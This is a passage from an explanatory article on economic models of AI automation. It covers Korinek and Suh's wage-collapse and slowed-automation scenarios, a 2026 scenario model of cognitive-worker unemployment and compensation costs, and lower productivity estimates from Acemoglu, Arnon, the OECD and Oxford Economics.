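Each additional machine now has slightly less land or ore to work with, so the return on capital falls as the stock grows. When the return reaches 0.14, which just covers wear and impatience, people stop adding capital. But automation continues and eventually overtakes the capital stock, even if the list of tasks never ends. The wage then settles at 0.14 too, compared with 0.5 in the AGI worlds. Owners of the fixed factor always get 10 percent of output, so they earn more as output grows.

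In the paper's illustration, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, as in business as usual. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. Korinek and Suh don't state the rate of automation behind these dates, but it can hardly be the 1 percent of their business-as-usual world. At that rate, machines could do 69 percent of tasks after 25 years, and labour would have lost its scarcity by then only if the capital stock had shrunk to half its starting size. The illustration supports the claim that a fixed factor can make wages collapse even when the list of tasks is endless, but it doesn't show that wages would peak in about 10 years in an economy growing at 2 percent.

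The amount of growth before the standstill depends heavily on the fixed factor's 10 percent share of income. With that share, one unit of the fixed factor per worker, full automation and the paper's other settings, people would keep adding capital until each worker had more than 100,000 units. With a 30 percent share, they would stop at about 20 units. The formula also assumes that capital can always partly substitute for land, as skyscrapers do. If minerals or energy were harder to replace, growth would stop sooner.

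Restrepo notes that his reassuring argument, that workers could always withdraw to a zone without machines, fails if the AGI economy uses a finite resource that human workers also need. Land is an obvious candidate, since people in the zone would need somewhere to live and farm.

### Jobs kept for people

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society keeps for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. In the model, society may allow a task to be automated only some time after the technology can do it, or never.

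Wages and output depend on how much work people keep. If society permanently reserved 20 percent of all tasks for people, labour would be scarce whenever there were more than 4 units of capital per worker. The economy starts with 4.6, so wages would always stay above the return on capital. They could still fall by more than half, from 1.40 to 0.62, if machines took over all the other tasks before the capital stock had grown. As capital accumulated, wages would recover and eventually level off at about three times their starting level. If society reserved only 5 percent, rapid automation would push wages down to the return on capital, and they would recover only after capital had passed 19 units per worker. In the long run, though, they would reach about 35 times their starting level, because people would have a monopoly on a small but indispensable part of an economy producing almost 14 times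 as much as it would with the 20 percent reserve.

That result depends mostly on the work being indispensable. The model assumes the rest of the economy can't grow without a priest's work, whereas Restrepo lists judicial and religious work as possible examples of supplementary work. If he is right, two of Korinek and Suh's three examples wouldn't multiply anyone's wages.

The reserve may also shrink. Korinek and Suh mention that it could become hard to defend human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and that people might one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. In his 2024 paper, Korinek goes through eight reasons why demand for human work might outlast AGI. He considers four of them temporary:

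- machines take time to build and spread;
- much know-how isn't written down;
- customers don't trust machines yet;
- the law requires a human.

Korinek expects some doctors and lawyers to act as a "human veneer" during this period, passing on an AI's advice. The other four rest on human nature and values: the wish for a real human connection, the pleasure of watching people compete or perform, religious belief, and the need for people to judge whether AI systems behave as humans want. He thinks these could last longer, but expects that they too will erode as machines improve and people get used to them.

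### Slowing automation down

A government could limit automation to the pace at which wages grow fastest, 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year, instead of permanently protecting particular jobs. Korinek and Suh apply this limit to the baseline AGI world. For about 14 years, the government doesn't need to intervene, because machines have taken over fewer tasks than they would have at a steady 9 percent a year. About a tenth of all tasks are then left to people. In the next year, firms may automate about 1 percent of all tasks, where the technology would have allowed 2 percent, and the permitted amount shrinks every year. Under this limit, wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing.

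In the aggressive world, machines take over the remaining tasks at a rate of 20 percent a year from the start. That is above the 18 percent rate at which wages collapse, so the government would have to step in on the first day.

The slowed economy eventually gives up almost all of its potential output, but it isn't poor. In Korinek and Suh's formulas, its growth also approaches 18 percent a year, but so slowly that it falls ever further behind. The household in the model would prefer full automation because it owns the machines as well as earning the wage. The argument for slowing down applies to people who own little capital and don't expect others to share the gains with them.

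A government would also need to know the right speed. Under the published settings it is 9 percent, which is half of the 18 percent only because the elasticity is 0.5. If A were really 0.3, the best speed would be 4 percent and wages would collapse at anything above 8 percent, so a government that allowed 9 percent because it trusted the published settings would cause a collapse.

### Workers of unequal skill

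In Korinek and Suh's extension with unequal workers, those whom machines have overtaken earn A, the same as a unit of capital, and are counted as part of the capital stock in the equations.

Unequal skill lowers total output but can raise total pay. With the starting capital stock of 4.6 and machines able to do 80 percent of tasks, identical workers each earn 0.62 because they all crowd into the remaining fifth of the work. If machines have instead overtaken half the workers, that half earn 0.5 each, while the others earn 1.89 because they no longer face competition from the overtaken half. Output per worker falls from 2.8 to 2.4, but average pay nearly doubles. An official looking at average wages would therefore think the labour market was healthy, even though half the workers were no longer scarce.

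The people at the top needn't be the best educated. Walking across uneven ground takes a machine a lot of compute, so it ranks as a complex task even though people find it effortless. Korinek also cites early evidence that generative AI helped less skilled and less experienced workers more than their expert colleagues, which he reads as the start of a devaluation of professional skills. In the model, workers with long training also have more to lose, because what they have learned becomes worthless once machines overtake them.

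The extension still uses a single scale of skill. A carer and a programmer have different skills, but the model can only place one further along the scale than the other. It is therefore better at showing that a few workers may prosper while most don't than at identifying those few.

### When compute is scarce

The baseline model lets firms move capital freely between tasks, but in reality some capital can't be moved this way. A warehouse, for example, can't be used to run a language model. If a batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, firms must first build the compute to automate them, and wages fall and then recover, as the previous section noted.

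Suppose the batch is 10 percent of all tasks and the economy is at the paper's starting point. The first unit of compute replaces a worker and earns what the worker earned, 1.40 a year. Ordinary capital earns 0.16, so all new investment goes into compute. As compute accumulates, it displaces workers from the batch into the remaining tasks, and the wage falls to about 1.12. By then no workers are left in the batch, although compute is only about 7 percent of the original capital stock.

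After that, more compute no longer displaces anybody. It makes the economy more productive, so the wage recovers to about 1.33, while the return on compute drops steeply. The special profits disappear when compute reaches about 16 percent of the original capital stock and its return equals that on other capital, 0.27. Further investment of all kinds then raises wages as usual.

In this example, the high returns on compute and the fall in wages are both temporary. High profits on chips are therefore weak evidence that owners of compute will permanently take most of the income. But Korinek and Suh warn that the adjustment may last a long time, and another advance could begin before it ends. If automation proceeds slowly and steadily, firms build the specialised capital as they need it, and neither the high returns nor the fall in wages occurs.

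### Which results depend on the settings

Wages collapse under full automation whatever the saving rate, elasticity or speed, provided that one unit of capital replaces one worker at every task. The labour share then tends to zero as long as capital keeps growing. Restrepo reaches the same result for the labour share with a much more general production function, so the fall in the labour share is the best supported of the long-run results.

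The size of the wage fall is much less certain. It depends on the elasticity as well as on A. With the same starting labour share and return on capital, the wage would fall by about 51 percent at an elasticity of 0.8 and by about 85 percent at 0.2. Growth after full automation would be 18 percent in both cases, because how well one task replaces another no longer matters once machines can do every task.

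Even the boom depends on the value chosen for A. If A were 0.18, growth after full automation would be 2 percent a year, no faster than in business as usual, and wages would still end up equal to the return on capital. Korinek and Suh also let machines do research, which raises both A and the wage that remains after the collapse over time. This could eventually make workers better off than they were at the start.

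Wages could also rise or fall before full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, AI never makes people better at the tasks they keep. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* allows AI to do so and finds that labour income can remain substantial as the economy approaches full automation, provided AI makes the remaining workers productive enough. Total pay can also shrink because fewer jobs need a person, while average pay in the remaining jobs rises.

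The dates are the least certain numbers. The 5- and 20-year figures come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton offered "without much confidence". The collapse in year 3 and the recovery in year 9 depend on similar assumed timetables, and also on the starting capital stock and the pace of saving.

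## What does the 2026 model with unemployment add?

In Korinek and Suh's model, workers whom machines overtake earn less but never become unemployed. Korinek and colleagues add unemployment in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, take many of their settings from US data, and divide workers into those whom AI affects directly and those whom it doesn't.

The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026, with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Not all five economists come from inside the company. Charles Jones is a professor at Stanford, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wiadomo kto zapłaci za rewolucję AI. Anthropic opublikował szokujące prognozy*. Korinek listed both the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute in *Transformative AI* (2026), his slides for a Bank of England keynote. Anthropic still has an interest in how people picture AI's effects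 because it sells AI, but the paper includes its equations and settings, so readers can check most of the arithmetic.

### Two groups of workers and seven inputs

The first group works in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62.4 percent of US workers. The second group works in all other occupations, from construction to cooking. The split is rough, since registered nurses count as cognitive workers because they belong to the official category of healthcare practitioners, yet Anthropic names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

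Each task consists of many *instances*. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance of it. AI may do some instances while people do the rest.

A scenario consists of seven inputs. The values are for the start of 2030.

| Input | Meaning | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks, m | Share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with or take over | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
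| Diffusion, d | Share of the instances of those tasks that use AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task, a | Productivity gain on each such instance, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share, ψ | Share of AI-performed instances that machines do alone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks, ρ | New human tasks for each task automated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount, μ | Effectiveness of job search in the other group, relative to one's own | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
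| Posting speed, θ | Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A log gain of 0.30 makes the work about 1.35 times as productive, 0.45 makes it 1.57 times, and 0.80 makes it 2.2 times.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with the same values, 0.14 for affected tasks and 0.10 for diffusion, so AI performs about 1.4 percent of the economy's work at the start. The 0.14 comes from records of how people use Claude at work, with assistive use counted at half. The 0.10 is partly a judgement. In a Census Bureau survey in late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because firms that adopt AI use it for only a few of their tasks.

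From there, affected tasks and diffusion follow S-shaped curves to their assumed 2030 values. The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so today's data can't show which of them the economy is in.

Some of the assumptions have more evidence behind them than others. About half of the use of Claude's chat service and three quarters of the use through its programming interface already look like automation, so even an automation share of 0.90 isn't far from some current practice. New tasks appear at roughly the rate of recent decades in the modest scenario and not at all in the extreme one. The gain per task starts from field trials and studies of leading firms. Even the extreme value of 0.80 is half the gain of 1.6 that an Anthropic study estimated from conversations with Claude.

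Of the two frictions in finding new work, only the search discount is based on historical data, while the posting speeds are assumptions. In US data for 2010–19, 19 percent of job-finders from cognitive occupations took a job in the other group and 11 percent moved the opposite way, which implies a discount of 0.17. A discount fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09, because they crossed over less often than sales and office workers. The extreme scenario uses 0.04, lower than both estimates, on the reasoning that crossing is harder when many people try it at once. The posting speeds make the extreme scenario slightly less severe, because growing occupations recruit fastest in it.

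### From 0.24 to 32 percent

The first three inputs multiply to give the productivity effect of AI:

- modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012
- substantial: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.054
- extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24

Each of the three inputs is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is twenty times as large. Because the model multiplies the inputs, a low value for any one of them keeps the effect small. Korinek told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

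GDP rises by more than the productivity effect because automation also leads firms to build more capital. To a first approximation, and assuming that displaced workers find new jobs at once, the log gain in output per worker is

m·d·a + (1−ρ)·ψ·m·d − (1−σ)·ψ·m·d·a − σ·(0.4/0.6)·Δln r.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, set at 0.5, and 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of income that capital and labour receive before AI. Δln r is the rise in the cost of renting capital, about 0.8, 4.5 and 17 log points in the three scenarios. A log point is a hundredth of a log unit, which is close to 1 percent when changes are small.

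| Contribution, in log points | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain | 1.2 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| Extra capital to do the automated work | 1.0 | 6.8 | 27.0 |
| Capital saved because AI does the work more cheaply | −0.3 | −2.0 | −10.8 |
| Capital becoming more expensive | −0.3 | −1.5 | −5.6 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 1.6 | 8.6 | 34.6 |
| The same total in percent | 1.7 | 9.0 | 41 |
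| GDP gain in the full simulation, percent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |

The second row is the largest in the substantial and extreme scenarios. When a machine takes over a contract review, the lawyer can do other work and the firm needs more computing capacity. The economy then has the same number of workers and more capital. The third row is negative because cheaper AI needs less capital for each review, and customers don't buy enough additional reviews to offset the saving. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, while measured total factor productivity is only 13 percent higher.

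The approximation and the full simulation nearly agree in the first two scenarios but differ by almost 9 percentage points in the extreme one. Almost all of that gap comes from people who are out of work or still in occupations that need fewer workers. Approximation error explains little of it, because the paper's exact formula gives about 43 percent. The difficulty of changing jobs therefore reduces the potential gain in the extreme scenario by roughly a quarter.

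In the model, AI also speeds up research, but this adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

### What happens to workers

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Average wage, percent against no AI | 0 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
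| Cognitive wage | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice, because its extra output amounts to ten months of ordinary growth spread over about four years. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. The labour share falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment remains low by historical standards.

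The 15.4 percent growth rate in the extreme scenario covers the twelve months before January 2030, when AI use is spreading quickly. The model gives little reason to expect that rate to last, because by then AI performs nearly half of all cognitive work and can't do non-cognitive work.

Unemployment arises in two steps. First, AI reduces the demand for cognitive workers, but their wage falls too slowly for firms to keep all of them. Firms leave vacancies unfilled and then lay people off. Second, the laid-off workers look for both cognitive and other jobs, but few cognitive jobs are open and other employers seldom hire them. According to NPR, nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme scenario, and fewer than half of them find new ones.

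The 21.5 percent fall in employment covers cognitive occupations only. Since some of these workers find jobs in the other group of occupations, total employment falls by about 8 percent, or one job in twelve. The headline of NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning* has one in five jobs disappearing by 2030, although the article explains that the figure is limited to cognitive occupations.

Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* compares the extreme scenario with an earlier warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. Of the three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches that range, and only near the bottom of it. Unemployment as high as Amodei warned of would therefore require either assumptions close to or beyond those of the extreme scenario, or some factor that the model omits.

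### Why an electrician's wage rises

AI doesn't make electricians more productive in this model. But the economy produces more of everything else, and cheaper office work can't replace wiring. Anthropic gives the example that if AI speeds up designs and permits, more building projects go ahead, and each one needs construction workers.

How much wages rise depends on how many people move into these jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, wages in the other occupations rise by about twice the gap between the growth of output and the growth of their workforce. In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher than without AI, but the paper's equations imply a workforce only about 14 percent larger. If displaced workers could move freely, that workforce would grow by 39 percent, and everyone would earn the same wage, about 7 percent above its level without AI.

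Most of the 33.6 percent rise is therefore a premium for scarcity, which would shrink as more people changed occupations. Robots could also reduce it, but the model excludes rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and colleagues give this as the main reason for stopping in 2030.

The model also makes changing occupations look better than it usually is. Everyone earns the same wage before AI, and people who change groups immediately earn their new group's full wage. A laid-off manager who becomes an electrician in the extreme scenario therefore gets a large raise. In reality, people who lose a job and find another typically take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, and those who change occupation lose the most.

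### Capital takes much of the gain

Workers and owners of capital divide the productivity gain between them. To a first approximation,

0.6 × (change in wage) + 0.4 × (change in the rental price of capital) = 0.6·m·d·a.

If the price of capital doesn't change, as in the long run, the whole productivity gain goes to wages. In the substantial scenario, the average wage would then rise by about 5.5 percent. But AI suddenly increases the demand for computers and data centres, and firms can't build them all at once. Their rental price rises by 4.6 percent, which absorbs more than half of the gain, and the average wage rises by only about 2 percent.

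How much capital becomes available depends on the *elasticity of capital supply*. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, so a 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. They chose this value by halving a long-run estimate of about 6. It still implies more capital than ordinary saving would supply in five years, which they justify by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing equipment and that it takes only a year or two to build.

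The elasticity of capital supply determines whether the average wage rises or falls. At an elasticity of 1, the average wage in 2030 is 1.6 percent lower than without AI in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent lower in the extreme one. If capital were available without limit at the old price, it would be 5.6 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 30.1 percent higher in the extreme one. Depending on the elasticity, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 to 43 percent above its level without AI. So the finding that average wages rise isn't robust, but the labour share falls at every elasticity in the paper.

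The figure of 3 may also be generous for the extreme scenario. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so they demand a higher return. Korinek and Suh include this effect, and in their model savers need a net return of 40 percent a year to finance growth of 18 percent. The 2026 model leaves it out, and its savers finance growth of 15.4 percent at a net return of 8.3 percent. But foreign savers could supply part of the money, and a short burst of growth needs less saving than permanent growth does. Korinek and colleagues say that including the effect could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to add it.

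### Lower pay or lost jobs

The extreme scenario's 17.9 percent cognitive unemployment depends on how quickly the cognitive wage falls. In the baseline, half of the gap between the actual wage and the wage that would keep everyone employed closes within a year. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests very slow adjustment, but the pay of new hires responds quickly to productivity, so Korinek and colleagues chose a speed in between. The table shows the extreme scenario at other speeds.

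| Share of the wage gap left after a year | GDP | Cognitive wage | Other wages | Cognitive unemployment | Total unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wages adjust at once) | +36.6% | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 (baseline) | +32.4% | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.9 | +29.2% | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

With fully flexible wages, almost nobody is out of work, but cognitive workers lose 42 percent of their pay. They stay in their old jobs instead of becoming electricians, so electricians become even scarcer. With very rigid wages, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, while those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI. A government that watched only unemployment or only wages could therefore miss most of the damage in one of these cases.

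### The cost of compensation

Total labour income in the extreme scenario is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI. Cognitive workers together earn 31 percent less, but gains for workers in other occupations roughly offset that loss. Capital income rises by 81 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in GDP.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its level without AI. Without AI, labour would receive 60 percent of GDP and cognitive workers would receive 62.4 percent of that, or about 37 percent of GDP. With AI, they lose 31 percent of this income, which equals about 11.6 percent of GDP without AI. Because GDP is a third larger with AI, the loss is about 9 percent of GDP with AI. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off after paying for the transfer.

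The transfer is roughly as large as the combined US public pension and health programmes for older people, Social Security and Medicare. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR that growth on this scale would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and that policymakers should get ready to spend. But total wages hardly rise, so most of the money would have to come from taxes on capital. Korinek and colleagues add that no government has made transfers of this size in response to a new technology. They point to the regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports, which received little compensation.

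Compensation looks affordable partly because of how the scenarios combine their inputs. The most disruptive scenario also has the largest productivity gains, but the two needn't go together. In one test, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's reach, use and productivity gain with the extreme values for the automation share, new tasks and job search, and set the elasticity of capital supply at 1. GDP then rises by only 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. This is the so-so automation of the clinic example at the scale of a whole economy, and it would probably be harder to manage politically than the extreme scenario.

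### Why there is no general wage collapse

Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios because machines eventually do all work. In the 2026 model, AI cannot do 37.6 percent of work even in the extreme scenario, which has the same effect as reserving every non-cognitive job for people. Human work therefore remains scarce, and the average wage rises at the baseline settings.

The cognitive group comes closest to a wage collapse. Its wage falls 42 percent when wages are flexible, which reflects how far demand for its work has dropped. In the baseline, wages fall slowly and some workers become unemployed, so the wage decline understates the drop in demand. Workers moving between the groups would eventually bring the two wages back together.

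The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent growth is close to the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's AGI worlds, but it comes from AI spreading through office work in a few years, whereas the 18 percent is a permanent rate after full automation.

The newer model also treats some things more simply than the older one. It has only one kind of capital, which comes from a fixed supply schedule instead of people's saving decisions. It has neither land nor a separate category for computers, although Korinek himself argues in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that economists must treat the two separately.

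### Objections and replies

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that the model calculates GDP from supply alone. People who lose their jobs spend less, so firms sell less and may lay off more people. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which could make the 11.9 percent unemployment in the extreme scenario too low. The model also omits demand from building data centres, which would push unemployment down. Because both effects are missing, nobody can tell from the model which would be larger. Korinek and colleagues leave out financial disruptions and catastrophic risks too.

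Some of the economists who read a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. These occupations can't easily grow in the model because it uses the same elasticity between all tasks, whether or not they belong to the same job. At equal wages, cheaper contract review raises demand for plumbing as much as for legal advice. In reality, it might bring lawyers more clients who also need advice and representation. If so, the model overstates the fall in cognitive employment. Anthropic lists this criticism as still open.

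Several reviewers pointed out that AI might raise the return to capital, and several that wages in the two groups might diverge. In response, the model's scenarios now include both effects, which produce many of the results above. More than one reviewer also argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth over the next decade. According to Nolan, they note that becoming 10 times richer in 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. Their argument doesn't rule out the extreme scenario, in which growth passes 10 percent only towards the end and GDP in 2030 is 40 percent higher than in mid-2026.

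Two of Moll's conditions for an AI growth explosion are more relevant. One is that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. The model already assumes they do so only in part, which is why the third row of the GDP table is negative. The other is that automation spreads far faster than it has in the past. The extreme scenario is open to doubt on this point because it requires diffusion to rise from 0.10 to 0.60 in three and a half years. If diffusion reached only 0.20, as in the modest scenario, the productivity effect would fall from 0.24 to 0.08, even with AI as capable as the extreme scenario assumes.

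## Why do some economists expect small gains and slow adoption?

Economists who expect small gains multiply much the same inputs as Korinek and colleagues, but use lower values. They expect AI to be a useful office tool that speeds up parts of many jobs. They think firms will take a decade or more to work it into their routines, and that annual growth will rise by a few tenths of a percentage point, or by about one point in the most optimistic estimates.

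This view is compatible with continued improvement in AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR that he expects the technology to keep developing very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, despite major new technologies. AI might likewise replace the boost that older technologies no longer give, instead of adding to it. The paper also mentions public resistance. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

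### Acemoglu's four numbers

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied four numbers to estimate how much AI would raise US TFP over ten years:

- AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, measured by what they cost.
- Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks.
- Where they do, labour costs fall by 27 percent.
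- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 4.6 percent of all tasks, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of about 14 percent on each task. Multiplying these two results gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 27 percent is the average of two experimental results. An AI assistant raised the number of customer-service cases workers completed by 14 percent, and ChatGPT made basic professional writing 40 percent faster. Acemoglu argues that even 0.66 percent may be too high, because experiments like these cover work that is easy to learn and easy to judge. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no clear measure of success. He therefore lowers the estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

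### Why multiplying is enough, if the change is small

The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. In an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by that gain times the activity's share of the economy. If a clinic spends 5 percent of its budget on record-keeping, and software makes record-keeping 14 percent cheaper, the clinic saves 0.7 percent of its budget. Rearranging the staff's work afterward adds almost nothing, because an efficient clinic had already made every profitable rearrangement.

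The theorem applies only to small changes, because it holds each activity's share of value fixed. The clinic described earlier depends equally on paperwork and examinations, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Making paperwork 10 percent more productive raises output by 4.8 percent, close to the 5 percent that the theorem predicts. If paperwork becomes ten times as productive, the theorem predicts 3.2 times the output, well above the 1.8 times calculated earlier, because the price of paperwork has fallen so far that its share of the clinic's value has dropped from 50 to 9 percent. With an elasticity of 2, that share would rise to 76 percent, and the theorem would underestimate the increase in output.

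If tasks are complements, as most of these models assume, the theorem overstates the benefit of a large improvement, but the error is negligible for savings as small as Acemoglu's. His estimate is low because his inputs are low and because the formula counts only cheaper or more productive work on tasks. It would leave out any gain from AI that speeds up research, for example.

The mildest of the 2026 scenarios gives nearly the same result under this formula, about 0.7 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.6). The main difference is that Korinek and colleagues' scenario reaches this gain by 2030, while Acemoglu allows ten years.

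### Twice as many tasks, still a small gain

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applied the same formula for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He started from the same task ratings as Acemoglu but found that AI could affect 40 percent of the economy, compared with Acemoglu's 20 percent.

The ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the task AI could do: none, under half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all. They scored each group from 0 to 1 and gave the 50-to-90 group 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task. Since he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half, he left the whole group out. Arnon included it with a weight of 70 percent, the middle of its range.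 Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better, so 20 percent looks too low.

Exposure also varies widely by occupation around the 40 percent average. Arnon puts it at 76 percent for office and administrative support, 23 percent for nurses and other healthcare practitioners, and 9 percent for construction. Only about 1 percent of employment is in jobs that AI could do in full with little human oversight.

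Even with double the exposed share, Arnon projects a small gain, because he also assumes that firms will automate only 23 percent of the exposed tasks. The automated tasks account for just under 10 percent of GDP, a share he expects to grow to about 15 percent over two decades. He assumes that labour-cost savings will rise from 25 to 40 percent as AI improves. If labour makes up 60 percent of the cost, the long-run gain is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.6, or 3.6 percent, close to the 3.7 percent he projects for 2075.

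Slow adoption delays most of this gain. Arnon projects that TFP and GDP will be only 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than they would be without AI. AI's contribution to annual growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in the early 2030s, then falls to less than 0.04. After that, the economy remains larger than it would have been but grows only slightly faster.

The 23 percent figure is the weakest input in both calculations. It comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and a firm that uses computer vision often has to pay for a system built around its own cameras and products. A firm can rent a language model and use it for many tasks, which spreads the cost. The firm still has to reorganise work and check the output, so the share of exposed tasks worth automating may not be close to 100 percent. But if it were half, Acemoglu's estimate would rise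 to 1.4 percent, and Arnon's would also roughly double.

Arnon's estimate leaves out changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and effects on innovation. He notes that quality could fall and that the effect on innovation could be positive or negative, so these omissions don't all make the estimate too low.

### Electricity, computers or mobile phones

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, get larger estimates using a similar method. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over a decade. The range in a later version is 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*.

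Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the estimates to the other G7 countries. For each sector, they multiply the gain per task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by the share of firms that use AI in their core business. They set the gain per task at 30 percent, slightly above Acemoglu's 27 percent, but apply it to all inputs rather than labor alone, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. Their total saving per task is therefore about twice Acemoglu's 14 percent.

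The scenarios base the speed of adoption on earlier technologies. AI spreads like electricity in the slow scenario, like computers and the internet in the medium one, and like mobile phones in the fast one. By 2034, between 30 and about 60 percent of businesses in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany use AI in this sense, compared with 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan.

In finance or software, where AI could affect 50 to 80 percent of tasks, these inputs give a gain of 4.5 percent (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) to 14.4 percent (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3) over the decade. In parts of farming or construction, where AI could affect 10 percent of tasks, slow adoption would yield 0.9 percent. Countries with more finance and professional services therefore gain more. Filippucci and colleagues project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United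 States and Britain, but 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan.

These numbers are small only compared with those in the AGI scenarios. Information technology added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth during the mid-1990s boom, so the fast scenario would bring a similar one.

Slow adoption limits the OECD estimates most, but uneven gains across sectors also lower them. When AI makes financial or legal services cheaper, customers may not buy many more of them. Sectors that improve slowly then make up a growing share of GDP and lower average growth. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. Filippucci and colleagues find that it offsets part of the gain if AI helps only a few knowledge-intensive sectors, and offsets less if robots extend the gains to manual work.

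### A consultancy's four pathways

*The economic impact of AI*, by the consultancy Oxford Economics, sets out four scenarios. Oxford Economics sells forecasts and scenarios, so it has a commercial reason to publish them. In its central scenario, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5 percent over the next decade. The gain is small because AI spreads steadily rather than abruptly, which also gives workers time to change jobs, so unemployment doesn't rise for long.

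The other three pathways change adoption, productivity gains or the labour market:

- In *Breakthrough*, firms adopt AI quickly and workers move easily into new jobs. GDP in the G7 countries is 8 percent higher in 2060.
- In *Disruption*, the productivity gains are similar, but rigid labour markets leave many people unemployed for structural reasons.
- In *Disappointment*, adoption and productivity fall short of what financial markets already expect, and G7 GDP is 4 percent lower in 2060.

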